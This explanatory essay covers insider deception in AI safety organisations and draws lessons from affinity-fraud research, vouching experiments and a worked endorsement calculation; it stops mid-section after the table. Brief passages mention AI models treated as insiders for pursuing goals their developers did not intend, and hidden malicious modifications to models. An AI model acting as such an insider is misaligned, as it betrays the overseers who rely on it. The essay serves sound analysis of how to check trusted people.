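# Insider deception in close-knit AI safety organisations: how trust weakens scrutiny and how to check people who are trusted

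## What insider deception is, and why AI safety organisations rely on trust

Insider deception happens when someone with authorised access to an organisation deliberately misleads colleagues about what they are doing, what they want, who they answer to or what they have found. In a small organisation with a strong mission, it rarely looks like a security matter. Suppose a researcher asks the board of an AI laboratory for access to a version of its newest model without the usual safety filters, so that she can look for dangerous behaviour before release. She has worried about AI risk for a decade, half the board has had dinner at her house, and two people everyone respects have offered to vouch for her. The request is probably honest, but the board must decide whether anything it knows about her amounts to a check on her honesty or shows only that she belongs to the same community.

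### Affinity fraud and some other terms

Affinity fraud is fraud aimed at members of a group by someone who belongs to it, or pretends to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Affinity Fraud* lists churches, ethnic groups, immigrant communities and workforces, even military ones, among the targets. The fraudster almost always promotes an investment that does not exist or lies about one that does. Many schemes pay early investors with later investors' money, so the returns look real for a while.

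A fake fund can take a congregation's savings because people treat membership as evidence of honesty and stop asking for the evidence they would want from a stranger. The same might happen in an AI laboratory. But the comparison may be weaker than it looks, because a laboratory's most valuable assets are files and know-how, and its staff join through hiring rather than a sales pitch.

Definitions of "insider" differ. Until 2023 NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, used the word only for a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access. In May of that year NPSA widened it to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and used a separate term, "insider threat", for the harmful minority. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, stay closer to the old sense, defining an insider as a person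 who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They point out that everyone qualifies under NPSA's wording. That breadth is an advantage for a close-knit organisation, because a rule about insiders then applies to everyone with access, including contractors, the chief executive and people who are well liked, without implying that any of them is under suspicion.

Insider deception is narrower than insider risk, which NPSA takes to include unintended harm. A researcher deceives her colleagues if she tells them a result is solid when she knows it is weak, but not if she has misread her data. The insiders discussed here are people, although Martin and Mercer now also treat AI models as insiders if the models pursue goals their developers did not intend, as does *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026).

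Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. The US government definition in NTIA's *Glossary* covers weights from the main training run, weights saved at intermediate points and weights of later, specialised versions, so one model can leave several sets of files worth stealing. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. RAND, an American research institute, describes a thief's ability to abuse the weights as "nearly unrestrained".

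An honesty audit checks a person's or organisation's statements against evidence that they do not control. This is close to what Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. One of their examples is a figure for the computing power used to train a model. An auditor who only records the company's figure has not verified it. Checking the figure against the machines' usage logs comes closer to verification, provided that company staff could not have edited the logs first.

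### Who the community is

The AI safety community is the overlapping network of researchers, laboratories, evaluators, funders and forums concerned with severe risks from AI. It is small. Organisations devoted to the subject had perhaps a thousand full-time staff in 2025, though that count misses many academics.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the money and the most capable models. People call them labs, though they are businesses that sell products. Outside evaluators test new models before release and publish what they find. The most notable are Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), according to *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum essay by a community member who dislikes their work.

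Much of the funding for AI safety outside the AI companies comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. A close-knit group of like-minded donors also funds MATS and ARENA, two programmes that train newcomers to the field. The article discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which illustrates how hard it is to find an independent observer.

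Researchers talk on LessWrong, a public forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must gain "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. Writers usually earn this trust by publishing good work on LessWrong, so it rests partly on a record that anyone can read. The rule also leaves room for vouching, where members accept one member's assurance that someone can be trusted instead of checking directly.

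People often move between these organisations, and METR shows why that is hard to avoid. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it makes heavy use of free access to AI models. But Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has also hired from the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and from 80,000 Hours, which recruits and advises people on careers in effective altruism. The founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the labs' arguments for the safety of their models are growing more complex, and judging them takes people who might otherwise work at the labs, so METR has to compete for the same staff. It is much harder for an evaluator to find experts with no friends at an AI company than to turn down the company's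 money.

AI safety organisations are also connected through marriages and shared origins. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When Transformer described the connection, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his wife, Ajeya Cotra, was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's website lists Cotra among its technical staff.

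Holden Karnofsky has worked in nearly every part of this network. He ran Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, took a post at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policies. According to the biographical article *Holden Karnofsky*, in 2017 he married Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its president, and he once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Karnofsky has been open about these ties. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, which announced his think-tank job, he wrote that he would have no authority over grants there and that readers would have to decide for themselves how to weigh his conflict of interest. This openness is what one would hope for from someone in his position, but outsiders can tell from it only that they should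 discount his arguments somewhat, not by how much.

These ties are not evidence that anybody lied. Transformer's sources thought people generally handle the conflicts in good faith. The article also suggests that it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab, and that some people in effective altruist and LessWrong circles only live with, date and socialise online with others in those circles. This is a reporter's impression, not a survey, but the documented cases fit it.

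### What trust buys

Relying on trust also has advantages. Martin and Mercer define trust as an intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of someone, and they hold that high trust brings organisations benefits well beyond security. They also concede that many personnel security processes and customs have little empirical evidence behind them, which is a reason not to assume that more procedure is always better.

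In AI safety, the main benefit of trust is speed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet applicants he doesn't know but can simply message people he does. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. If a finding concerns a model that its developer will replace within the year, a friend's careful reading now may be more useful than a stranger's review months later.

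Trust can also make criticism franker. Transformer credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, quick, good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely offer. A researcher who trusts her colleagues can show them a half-finished experiment and hear that it is broken before her reputation depends on it. Formal review can involve a lot of paperwork without much scrutiny. One former OpenAI employee described the company's process for clearing publications as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, and said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look.

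Security without trust has drawbacks too. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined how to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Against the most capable states, a company might need isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. A lab that imposed all of these measures on everyone would do less research, including safety research.

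Altair's shortcut is a reasonable way to judge competence, since he has presumably seen his acquaintances' work. But he may not have seen anything that bears on their loyalties, and the shortcut saves him the same amount of time whether he has or not. It also becomes less reliable as the field grows. Applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, so a growing share of the people members vouch for are likely to be friends of friends.

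### Four kinds of deceiver

Colleagues can misjudge a trusted person in different ways, and a check that catches one kind of deceiver may be useless against another.

An impostor pretends to share the organisation's mission but never did. The SEC's description of affinity fraud includes people who only "pretend to be" members of the group. In an AI laboratory, an impostor would most likely want the model weights or research secrets, perhaps on behalf of a foreign state. Posing as a believer is not hard, because the community argues about its beliefs at length on public forums. Even world-class personnel security cannot remove the danger from foreign agents, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to what AI companies should tell regulators. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an impostor can learn some research insights without downloading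 anything, through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A recorder hidden in a meeting room could also capture them. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an untried case in which prosecutors allege that the defendant hid one.

Other insiders were sincere when they joined but now answer to someone else, who has paid them, threatened them or exploited a grievance. A background check at hiring would have found nothing, because their references and history are genuine. Martin and Mercer think insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside power, such as a criminal group or an intelligence service, recruits and directs them. Such insiders put model weights and the models themselves at risk, as well as money if they can approve payments. The scenarios in *Risk Reporting for Developers'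 Internal AI Model Use* include theft, misuse and malicious modification, and a hidden change to a model could remain after the person who made it has left. The guide adds that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders of this sort.

An insider who breaks rules for the cause is an awkward case for a mission-driven organisation, because colleagues are right that this person believes in the mission. Nobody has paid or threatened them. They might leak weights or documents to stop a project they consider reckless, secretly alter how a model is trained, move grant money to a purpose they think better, or overstate a result so that politicians will act on it. Lawful whistleblowing is different, even when the employee hides it from their managers. Common definitions of insider risk cover people who break rules for the cause because, as Pistillo and colleagues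 explain, harm counts even if the insider believes the action was righteous.

Sincere belief in an organisation's mission is evidence that someone is not an impostor, but it is very weak evidence that they will not deceive the board. It may even be a reason for concern, because someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake has a stronger motive to break a rule than someone who sees the work as a job. Many people who hold that view conclude that they must be scrupulously honest, but the board cannot tell from the belief alone which conclusion a person has drawn.

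A leader who misleads staff or the public mainly threatens the reliability of the organisation's public claims and the research results behind them, such as whether a model passed its tests or whether the company kept a safety commitment. Securing the model weights does not prevent this, and the leader may well decide what gets checked. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure that even an honest leader is under. Companies that judge whether their own systems are too risky to release also compete on speed and market position, and their safety teams can be pushed to narrow their scope or sign off early. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for talk of the downsides. Selective publication is not lying, but a dishonest leader could use the same control over what is published to deceive people.

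A dishonest leader can also put money at risk. Effective altruists learned this from Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to their causes, whom a New York jury convicted in 2023 of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company itself. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

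## What studies of fraud in religious, ethnic and professional networks found

People who say that close-knit groups are prone to fraud may mean that fraud is more frequent in them, that it costs more or lasts longer there, or that members check each other less. One of these claims can be true without the others. A congregation might hardly check its members and still suffer little fraud, because nearly all of them are honest. The difference matters to a board like the one in the earlier example, whose well-liked researcher wants an AI model without its safety filters. The board should trust her less than a stranger if shared belief made deception more frequent, but if it only reduces checking, the board can keep its good opinion of her and should simply do the check.

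Almost all of the research is about money, and much of it is about victims, who are easier to survey than fraudsters.

### Choosing an investor from one's own church

*Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization* (Dearden, Jasperson and Miller, 2024) reports a survey that asked 1,030 people in the United States which of two men they would rather invest with. Andrew goes to the respondent's church, where people respect him and others are investing with him, and he is friends with many of the respondent's friends. He says his machine-learning software trades commodity futures and will return between 50 and 300 per cent a year. The respondent knows nothing about his education. Jim is a stockbroker with a finance degree, a stranger to the respondent, and he expects a return of about 6 per cent a year.

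Thirty-six per cent of people chose Andrew, who has most of the signs of a fraudster. Dearden and colleagues scored religiosity from five questions, and scores in their sample spanned 21 points. Each extra point raised the odds of choosing Andrew by 4 per cent, which compounds to odds about 2.3 times as high for the most religious respondents as for the least religious. But people who chose Andrew scored on average only about a point and a half higher than those who chose Jim, and the statistical model explained very little of the variation in people's choices.

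The results don't support the abstract's further claim that the choice was linked, "to a lesser extent", with trust. The survey measured trust with one question about people in general, and the answers had no statistically significant relation to the choice in any test.

A bigger problem is that Andrew and Jim differ in more than church membership. Someone might pick Andrew because of the church or because he offers 300 per cent rather than 6. Younger people chose him more often, which could reflect an appetite for risk. The phrase "your church" also means little to respondents who don't have one, so the religiosity score may partly measure whether there was any affinity to exploit. A follow-up experiment could give both men the same prospects and vary which one belongs to the church. The survey is weak evidence that a shared religion makes a dubious offer more attractive, and it wasn't designed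 to show how often such offers are made.

### How a Ponzi scheme spreads through a group

Many affinity frauds are Ponzi schemes, which use new investors' money to pay earlier investors. If a promoter takes $10,000 from each of ten members of a congregation, promises 20 per cent a year, and spends $30,000 on himself, he has $70,000 left and owes $20,000 a year in returns. He can pay everyone on time for three years without investing anything. By then each member has received $6,000 and has little reason to doubt that the original $10,000 is safe. In the fourth year he owes $20,000 but has only $10,000, so he needs new investors. He can last longer if members leave their returns in the fund, but the scheme will collapse if several of them want their capital back at once.

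Those three years of punctual payments also turn members into recruiters, because someone who has received $6,000 can sincerely recommend the fund to a friend. The North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state and provincial regulators, warns of con artists who sell first to a few prominent members of a group and then use their names to sell to the rest. Perri and Brody (2012), in *The optics of fraud*, describe offenders who convince a respected community or religious leader that the investment will benefit everyone. The leader then persuades his followers, who are right to believe he is honest but are relying on someone who has not checked the investment.

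The best record of how such recommendations spread comes from WinCapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that people could join only if an existing member invited them. This allowed Rantala (2019), in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, to trace who invited whom, using police interviews with more than 3,000 investors. The number of people each member invited roughly followed a power law, with most members inviting few people or none and a handful inviting a great many. Investors put in more money when the person who invited them was older and better educated than they were and had a higher income. According to CIO's *What Ponzi Schemes Can Teach Investors*, Rantala suggested that people prefer to judge the person recommending an investment rather than the investment. The interviews cover only people who joined, so they don't show how many others turned down an invitation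 from the same respected friend.

Groups can also be slow to report a fraudster or stop trusting him. The regulators' association says that victims too often try to settle the matter among themselves instead of going to the authorities. Dearden and colleagues cite an American case involving religious investors in which, according to the prosecutor, some victims still believed the fraudster would repay everyone in full even after he had confessed and pleaded guilty.

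### The Madoff case

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran the best-known fraud of this kind. It counts as both a religious and an ethnic case because he was Jewish and, as Dearden and colleagues describe, disproportionately targeted wealthy Jewish foundations and organisations. His victims included the women's organisation Hadassah and the writer and Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel.

Madoff's earliest clients were wealthy Jews like himself, and their presence reassured later clients. He told clients that he was earning steady returns, but he put their money in a bank account and paid withdrawals from the same account. Anyone who asked an existing client about the fund would have heard nothing alarming, because the client had received professional-looking statements and, on request, real money.

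An accounting firm audited Madoff's business, and the SEC investigated him several times without finding the fraud. Nash, Bouchard and Malm (2017), in *Twisting trust*, cite research suggesting that many investors took this as a reason not to look further. In 2008, the financial crisis led clients to ask for their money back. Madoff confessed to his family, his sons turned him in, and the authorities arrested him that December. A judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

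The Madoff case is good evidence that affinity can get a fraud started, but poor evidence that affinity kept this one going for so long. The first clients fit the common account of misplaced loyalty, but later ones fit it less well. By the 2000s, investors with no connection to Madoff's community could point to decades of payments, an auditor and a regulator as reasons to trust him, and many of them lost money too.

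The collapse of Madoff's firm also hurt advisers who had done nothing wrong. Charities, universities and wealthy individuals disclosed at the time that they had invested more than $20 billion with the firm, according to *Trust Busting* (Gurun, 2016), a summary of a study with two colleagues. The full study, also titled *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018), used where the victims lived to compare communities that the fraud had hit with communities that it had not. Residents of the affected communities withdrew money from investment advisers and put more into banks, and advisers there were more likely to close. Advisers who were able to steal from their clients lost more business than others, while those who offered services that build trust, such as financial planning, lost less. The researchers concluded that the loss of trust spread through social networks.

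The study's data cover areas rather than individuals, and Stoffman told Newswise that the researchers couldn't follow what each person did with their money. The study also examines only what happened after the fraud ended, so it can't show that affinity caused anything. It is relevant to a close-knit field because the exposure of one deceiver can lead people who never met him to stop trusting his honest colleagues.

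### Longer schemes, but not clearly larger ones

Finding out whether affinity helps a fraudster requires comparing different frauds. In *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (2015), Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues collected 376 Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012, and used court filings and press releases to record how each fraudster was connected to the victims. Most of the schemes were much smaller than Madoff's. The median scheme raised $14.7 million from 150 investors and ran for about three years.

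The SEC mentioned family or friends among the victims in 11 per cent of the schemes, a shared religion in 10 per cent, a shared ethnic background in 7 per cent and elderly victims in 17 per cent. The paper puts the share of schemes with an affinity link or elderly victims at 46 per cent, but that figure equals the sum of the separate categories, which counts about a tenth of the schemes more than once. The real share is probably closer to a third. Many fraudsters instead found strangers through websites and the mass media.

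Deason and colleagues then tested whether affinity was associated with a scheme's success, measured by how long it lasted, how much it raised and what share the fraudster kept. Schemes lasted about 20 per cent longer for each additional affinity link, after they adjusted for differences such as marketing methods and the number of perpetrators. They found no statistically significant effect on the money raised or the share kept, although the abstract suggests otherwise. The estimate for money raised was positive but imprecise, so a moderate effect is still possible. Payment for recruitment was a much better predictor of money raised, with schemes that gave commissions or referral rewards raising about 60 per cent more.

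These schemes may have lasted longer because victims who trusted the fraudster were reluctant to report the fraud, as regulators describe. The researchers counted a scheme as over on the day the SEC first filed a case, so later complaints would have made it last longer. Alternatively, the SEC may have learned more about the victims of long-running schemes and so recorded more links for those schemes. The court filings don't show which explanation is correct.

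In the same paper, Deason and colleagues also examined whether trusting places have more fraud. Utah, where many people belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, had 5.6 prosecuted schemes per million residents, the most of any state. Across all the states, though, those with more religious adherents had fewer schemes after adjusting for population, income, policing and other differences. States where more residents told pollsters that they trusted others had somewhat more schemes, but in the main test that link could have been due to chance (p = 0.13), and the evidence for it was only slightly stronger in most of the alternative versions. Neither result deserves much confidence, because the comparison covers only 50 states and the District of Columbia.

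### What the Eron investors checked

Researchers had a rare chance to ask many victims of one fraud, at Eron Mortgage Corporation in British Columbia, Canada, what they had done before investing. Brian Slobogian founded the company with no experience of mortgage broking. He and his partner, Frank Biller, raised about 240 million Canadian dollars from more than 2,200 people between 1993 and 1997. They promised returns of 15 to 20 per cent on loans to property developers, moved money between projects without telling investors, and used new investments to pay the interest they owed. They advertised one project as worth $15 million when an appraisal put it at $2.5 million. In October 1997 the provincial regulator suspended Eron's registration and froze its accounts.

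In *Eron Mortgage Study*, Boyd (2005) surveyed Eron's investors for the province's securities commission and received 559 usable responses, a response rate of about 30 per cent. Most respondents had heard of Eron through family or close friends. They said they were convinced it was legitimate mainly by the good returns others were receiving, the number of people who had already invested, and the involvement of people they knew. Only 6 per cent had checked with a regulator, and 2 per cent had looked into the backgrounds of Slobogian and Biller, who had both been bankrupt before and had several failed businesses.

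Early investors in Eron lost the most, although people usually assume that early investors in a Ponzi scheme do well. Those who joined by 1995 lost about $115,000 on average, compared with less than $50,000 for those who joined in 1997. Interest had arrived on time, which made the early investors comfortable relying on much larger promises, so they kept investing more. Hardly anyone took their money out just because they had reached their goal.

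In earlier work on the case, Nash and colleagues had argued that the fraud spread from one investor to the next through trust in family and friends. For *Twisting trust*, they used the same survey to ask whether that trust had replaced checking. The 331 investors who could name someone who had persuaded them that Eron was legitimate named only 162 different people between them. About 47 per cent of these investors named only friends, relatives or fellow investors, while 15 per cent named only professionals, such as independent brokers or people who worked for regulators.

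The survey listed nine possible checks, from looking at photographs of a property to contacting the securities commission, and the average investor had made about two. People who relied only on friends, relatives and fellow investors made roughly half a check fewer than people who had listened to several kinds of adviser, which supports the claim that affinity reduces checking. But people who relied only on professionals made about 0.6 of a check fewer, so the cause may have been reliance on a single kind of trusted source, whether or not that source was a friend. Another possible explanation is that careful people both consult more kinds of adviser and make more checks.

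Checking did not protect these investors. Each additional check was associated with a loss about 14 per cent larger relative to household income, even after Nash and colleagues controlled for the size of the first investment. They think this is because Eron had falsified much of the material investors checked, including property prospectuses and statements of value. Reading the prospectus made investors more confident but no better informed. Testing Eron's honesty would have required something like an independent appraisal of the land.

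The survey covered only people who had invested, so its result doesn't show that checking is harmful. Anyone who made two phone calls, learned about the bankruptcies and walked away would have been left out. Investors who checked more may also have done so because they were planning to risk more. Nash and colleagues acknowledge that the survey reached only investors, and say their result doesn't show that due diligence is risky in general.

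The source of the advice made no significant difference to how much people eventually lost, although those persuaded by professionals made first investments about 50 per cent larger, relative to income, than those persuaded by friends and family.

Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied investors in an oil and gas company. *Diffusion of Fraud* (2003) examined how far personal networks, rather than impersonal channels, had drawn people into investing. Their second paper, as summarised by Nash and colleagues, found that investors with ties to the company's owners and employees were better protected, especially if they also did their own checks. But investors who relied on their ties were less likely to check, and those who relied on trust instead of checking lost 25 per cent more than those who combined the two.

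The two sets of results may differ because Eron was a fraud from the start, whereas the oil and gas company was a legitimate business that later turned to fraud. Its legitimate years would have produced real records to check and real relationships that an owner might not want to betray. Each finding comes from a single company, so we can't tell whether this explanation is right. If it is, checks should be more useful against a long-standing colleague who goes wrong than against someone who has prepared a false record from the beginning.

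### A Kenyan broker and his own ethnic group

A business owner's friends may not face the same risk of being cheated as members of the owner's ethnic group. In Kenya, a fraud at the stockbroker Nyaga hurt clients from the broker's own ethnic group most. Christopher Yenkey's *Tribes and Distrust* examines the fraud and separates the investors' choice of a broker from the broker's choice of whom to cheat.

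Ordinary people entering Kenya's young stock market needed a broker to handle their shares. Many chose one through their social networks, particularly in areas where ethnic tension put their group at risk. The broker Nyaga eventually had clients from almost all of the country's ethnic groups, so it could steal from outsiders as well as insiders. After the fraud was discovered, victims could register claims with the Investor Compensation Fund. Yenkey compared the claims with Nyaga's client list to see which clients it had cheated and which it had spared.

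According to an account published by the business school Chicago Booth, Yenkey found that belonging to the broker's ethnic group made a client more likely to be a victim. The risk was higher still for clients who lived where people's safety depended on their ethnic identity, and who therefore had the most reason to look for a broker from their own group. Yenkey's explanation is that members of a group assume they can trust each other, which gives a dishonest member an opening. A dishonest broker would therefore have reason to target clients from his own group, because they are less likely to suspect him.

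This study is better evidence than a list of affinity frauds because it includes people who dealt with the same firm and did not become victims. However, it identifies victims by their compensation claims, so it may miss people who never filed one. If members of the broker's own group were more reluctant to report him, the true difference would be larger than the one Yenkey measured. The study can't show whether Kenyans were wrong to prefer brokers from their own group, since Nyaga was one firm and most brokers may have treated their own people well.

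### Colleagues, classmates and lenders

AI researchers' relationships are more like those between colleagues than those within a congregation, so studies of professional networks should be closer to their situation. Anecdotes suggest that fraud clusters among financial advisers who have worked together, but the paper *Is Fraud Contagious?* points out that this could have several causes. Dishonest advisers might teach their colleagues to cheat. They might also seek out employers who tolerate cheating, or everyone in an office might be responding to the same bad incentives. Only in the first case would working together spread the fraud.

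*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) compared different kinds of ties between chief executives and the other top executives and directors of American public companies. Companies were more likely to commit fraud, and less likely to be caught, when the chief executive had appointed more of these colleagues. Ties through schools, former employers and social organisations had no significant effect. Because researchers see only detected frauds, they need statistical assumptions to separate the chance of fraud from the chance of detection, and those assumptions may be wrong. Still, the results suggest that a board should worry more about directors the chief executive appointed than about directors who studied with the chief executive.

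Shared background can lead to worse joint decisions even when nobody cheats. In *The Cost of Friendship* (2016), Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan studied venture capitalists, who often invest in young companies together. They were more likely to team up if they shared an ethnic background, school or former employer, and the investments they made with such partners were less likely to succeed. Investments with partners chosen for their ability were more likely to succeed. The researchers thought that similar partners made worse decisions after investing, rather than picking worse companies, which would fit a lack of mutual criticism. The study did not examine fraud, so it doesn't show whether similar people lie to each other more.

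The best evidence on the other side comes from a bank in India that rotated its loan officers between branches. *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (Fisman, Paravisini and Vig, 2017) used this policy to study borrowers who gained or lost an officer of their own religion or caste for reasons unrelated to their finances. Borrowers whose officer came from their own group received more credit and had to put up less collateral, and they repaid better, even after that officer had left. The researchers think officers knew more about borrowers from their own group and so could better tell who would repay.

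This design is stronger than that of the fraud studies, since neither side chose the other. It also suggests that shared background should help when people have information relevant to their decision and the outcome can be checked later. The officers had such information, and the bank could later see who had repaid. A laboratory is in a similar position when it judges a former colleague's competence, though not when it judges her loyalty.

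Social ties sometimes seem to affect choices without making the results better or worse. *Social Proximity to Capital*, a study that used Facebook data, found that institutional investors favour companies in regions to which they have stronger social ties. This effect was strongest when the companies were small and few analysts covered them, so professionals do rely on familiarity where other information is scarce. The same researchers found no evidence that these investments earned different returns on average.

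### What a collection of frauds leaves out

About 10 per cent of the schemes that Deason and colleagues studied involved a shared religion. Whether that is a lot depends on what share of honest investments are also between people of the same faith. If 20 per cent are, learning that the parties to a deal share a religion should halve the odds that it is a fraud. If only 2 per cent are, it should multiply those odds by five. None of the fraud studies counted honest deals, so the 10 per cent figure does not show whether a shared religion is a warning sign or a reassurance.

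Perri and Brody cite estimates that affinity fraud cost more than 90,000 Americans over $2.2 billion between 1998 and 2001. These losses show that the problem is serious, but not that members of close-knit groups cheat each other more often than strangers do. According to a Baptist News Global article, the SEC has not examined whether religious groups are more susceptible to fraud. The same article reports survey evidence that religious Americans trust others more and are trusted more by others. Both could make fraud easier, although religious people may also deserve the extra trust they receive.

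The sample also omits undetected frauds, which appears to skew it. In the analysis by Deason and colleagues, states with an SEC office had more than four times as many prosecuted schemes as otherwise similar states, although the researchers had thought that an office might deter fraud. Financial centres may attract both fraudsters and regulators, but it seems likely that the SEC also finds more fraud where it has staff, so the sample partly reflects where people looked.

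This could bias the results on affinity in either direction. If victims in close-knit groups complain later or not at all, prosecuted cases understate how many frauds rely on affinity. But SEC lawyers might be more inclined to mention a church or an immigrant community because it makes a case more compelling. Deason and colleagues caution that officials' incentives could affect what they tell courts and the public.

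The missing cases most weaken the claim that affinity makes fraud more frequent, because testing it requires honest deals for comparison. The Kenyan study supports the narrower claim that once a broker has decided to steal, his own group may be at greater risk. The evidence from Indian loans suggests the opposite, though it concerns repayment rather than fraud.

Claims about the size and length of frauds are easier to test, because researchers can compare detected schemes with each other. There is reasonable evidence that affinity frauds last longer than other frauds, and the 20 per cent estimate could be too low if the longest-running ones are still undetected. The evidence that they take more money is weak, and in the Eron case people made smaller first investments on friends' recommendations than on professionals' recommendations.

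The claim that affinity lowers checking has the most direct support, from both Eron and the oil and gas company. But the effect measured in Eron was modest, and professional advice seems to have had much the same effect as friendship. Nobody has studied people who heard about a fraud from someone they trusted, checked anyway and declined, and Nash and colleagues call for research that finds them. Until that research exists, a board has good grounds for checking an applicant whom everyone trusts, but no good evidence that she is more likely than a stranger to deceive it.

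## How shared belief and mutual trust reduce checking

The fraud studies suggest that people who rely on friends' recommendations check a little less, but they don't explain why. Group members may treat belonging as evidence of honesty, or pass on each other's assurances without checking them. They may find it awkward to ask a friend for proof. They may also assume that someone devoted to the cause wouldn't lie, or excuse a lie that serves it. A board needs to know which of these is happening because the remedies differ. Requiring proof from everyone makes asking less awkward, for example, but does little about colleagues who knowingly excuse a lie.

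### Judging other members by oneself

Honest people may trust other members of their group because they assume the others are like them. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2010), in *The Right Amount of Trust*, attribute much misplaced trust to this tendency, which psychologists call false consensus. They tested the idea with the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the sum grows before it arrives, and the second player decides how much to return. Players who behaved more honestly expected more honesty from others, even after several rounds.

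An organisation that hires honest people might be bad at spotting dishonest colleagues, because nearly everyone on its staff would assume that others are as honest as they are. Trust can also outlast the conditions that justified it. Butler and colleagues found that immigrants from high-trust countries were more likely than other immigrants to report that someone had cheated them, after adjusting for other differences. The pattern disappeared in the second generation, which had apparently learned from experience. A researcher who learned to trust people in a circle of thirty friends might similarly keep trusting its members after it had grown to a thousand.

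However, the players and survey respondents were judging people in general, not fellow members of a group. People probably extrapolate from themselves more readily when the other person resembles them, but these results don't show it. The assumption is usually correct in a group whose members are nearly all honest, but membership doesn't help to identify the exceptions, because impostors and insiders who have changed sides can express the same beliefs as everyone else.

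### Vouching without a fresh check

When four people praise an applicant, a board may assume that all four have examined her, when perhaps only one worked with her and told the other three that she was excellent.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people distinguish between several sources that agree and one source that is repeated. They asked 240 Americans to read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic article.

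People who had read about four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident than the third group, and people who had read about one expert four times were 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference could easily have been due to chance. Most people in the one-expert group could pick out the cited experts from a list afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition.

Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax proposal, to test whether these readers were assuming that journalists choose their experts with care and that a much-quoted expert is therefore probably a good one. The student writers plainly couldn't have verified anything, but the result was nearly the same. The effect appeared even in people who had just said that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

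*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* describes a more recent experiment in which 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims after reading mock social media posts about them. Most were again about equally convinced whether or not the people who agreed had used separate sources, though some found independent agreement more convincing.

Neither experiment involved vouching for a person, and the participants had little at stake. A board deciding on access to a dangerous model would presumably think harder. However, Yousif and colleagues found that people did discount repetition when the claim was about something a witness could see directly, such as an event. A board might do better if it asked each endorser what they had personally seen the applicant do. An answer such as "I worked with her for two years and she twice reported her own mistakes" is a first-hand account, whereas anyone could say "she's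 very trustworthy".

### What four endorsements are worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose one applicant in 100 is a deceiver, and anyone who examines an applicant has a 0.9 chance of endorsing an honest one and a 0.3 chance of endorsing a deceiver. Of a million applicants, 10,000 would be deceivers and 990,000 would be honest. The table shows how many in each group would have earned every endorsement so far, if each endorser made a separate judgement.

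| Independent endorsements | Deceivers left | Honest applicants left | Odds of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1 to 99 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 891,000 | 1 to 297 |
| 2 | 900 | 801,900 | 1 to 891 |
| 3 | 270 | 721,710 | 1 to 2,673 |
| 4 | 81 | 649,539 | 1 to 8,019 |

Each endorsement keeps 30 per cent of the deceivers and 90 per cent of the honest applicants, so it divides the odds of deception by three. Four endorsements divide the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, which lowers them from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 8,000.

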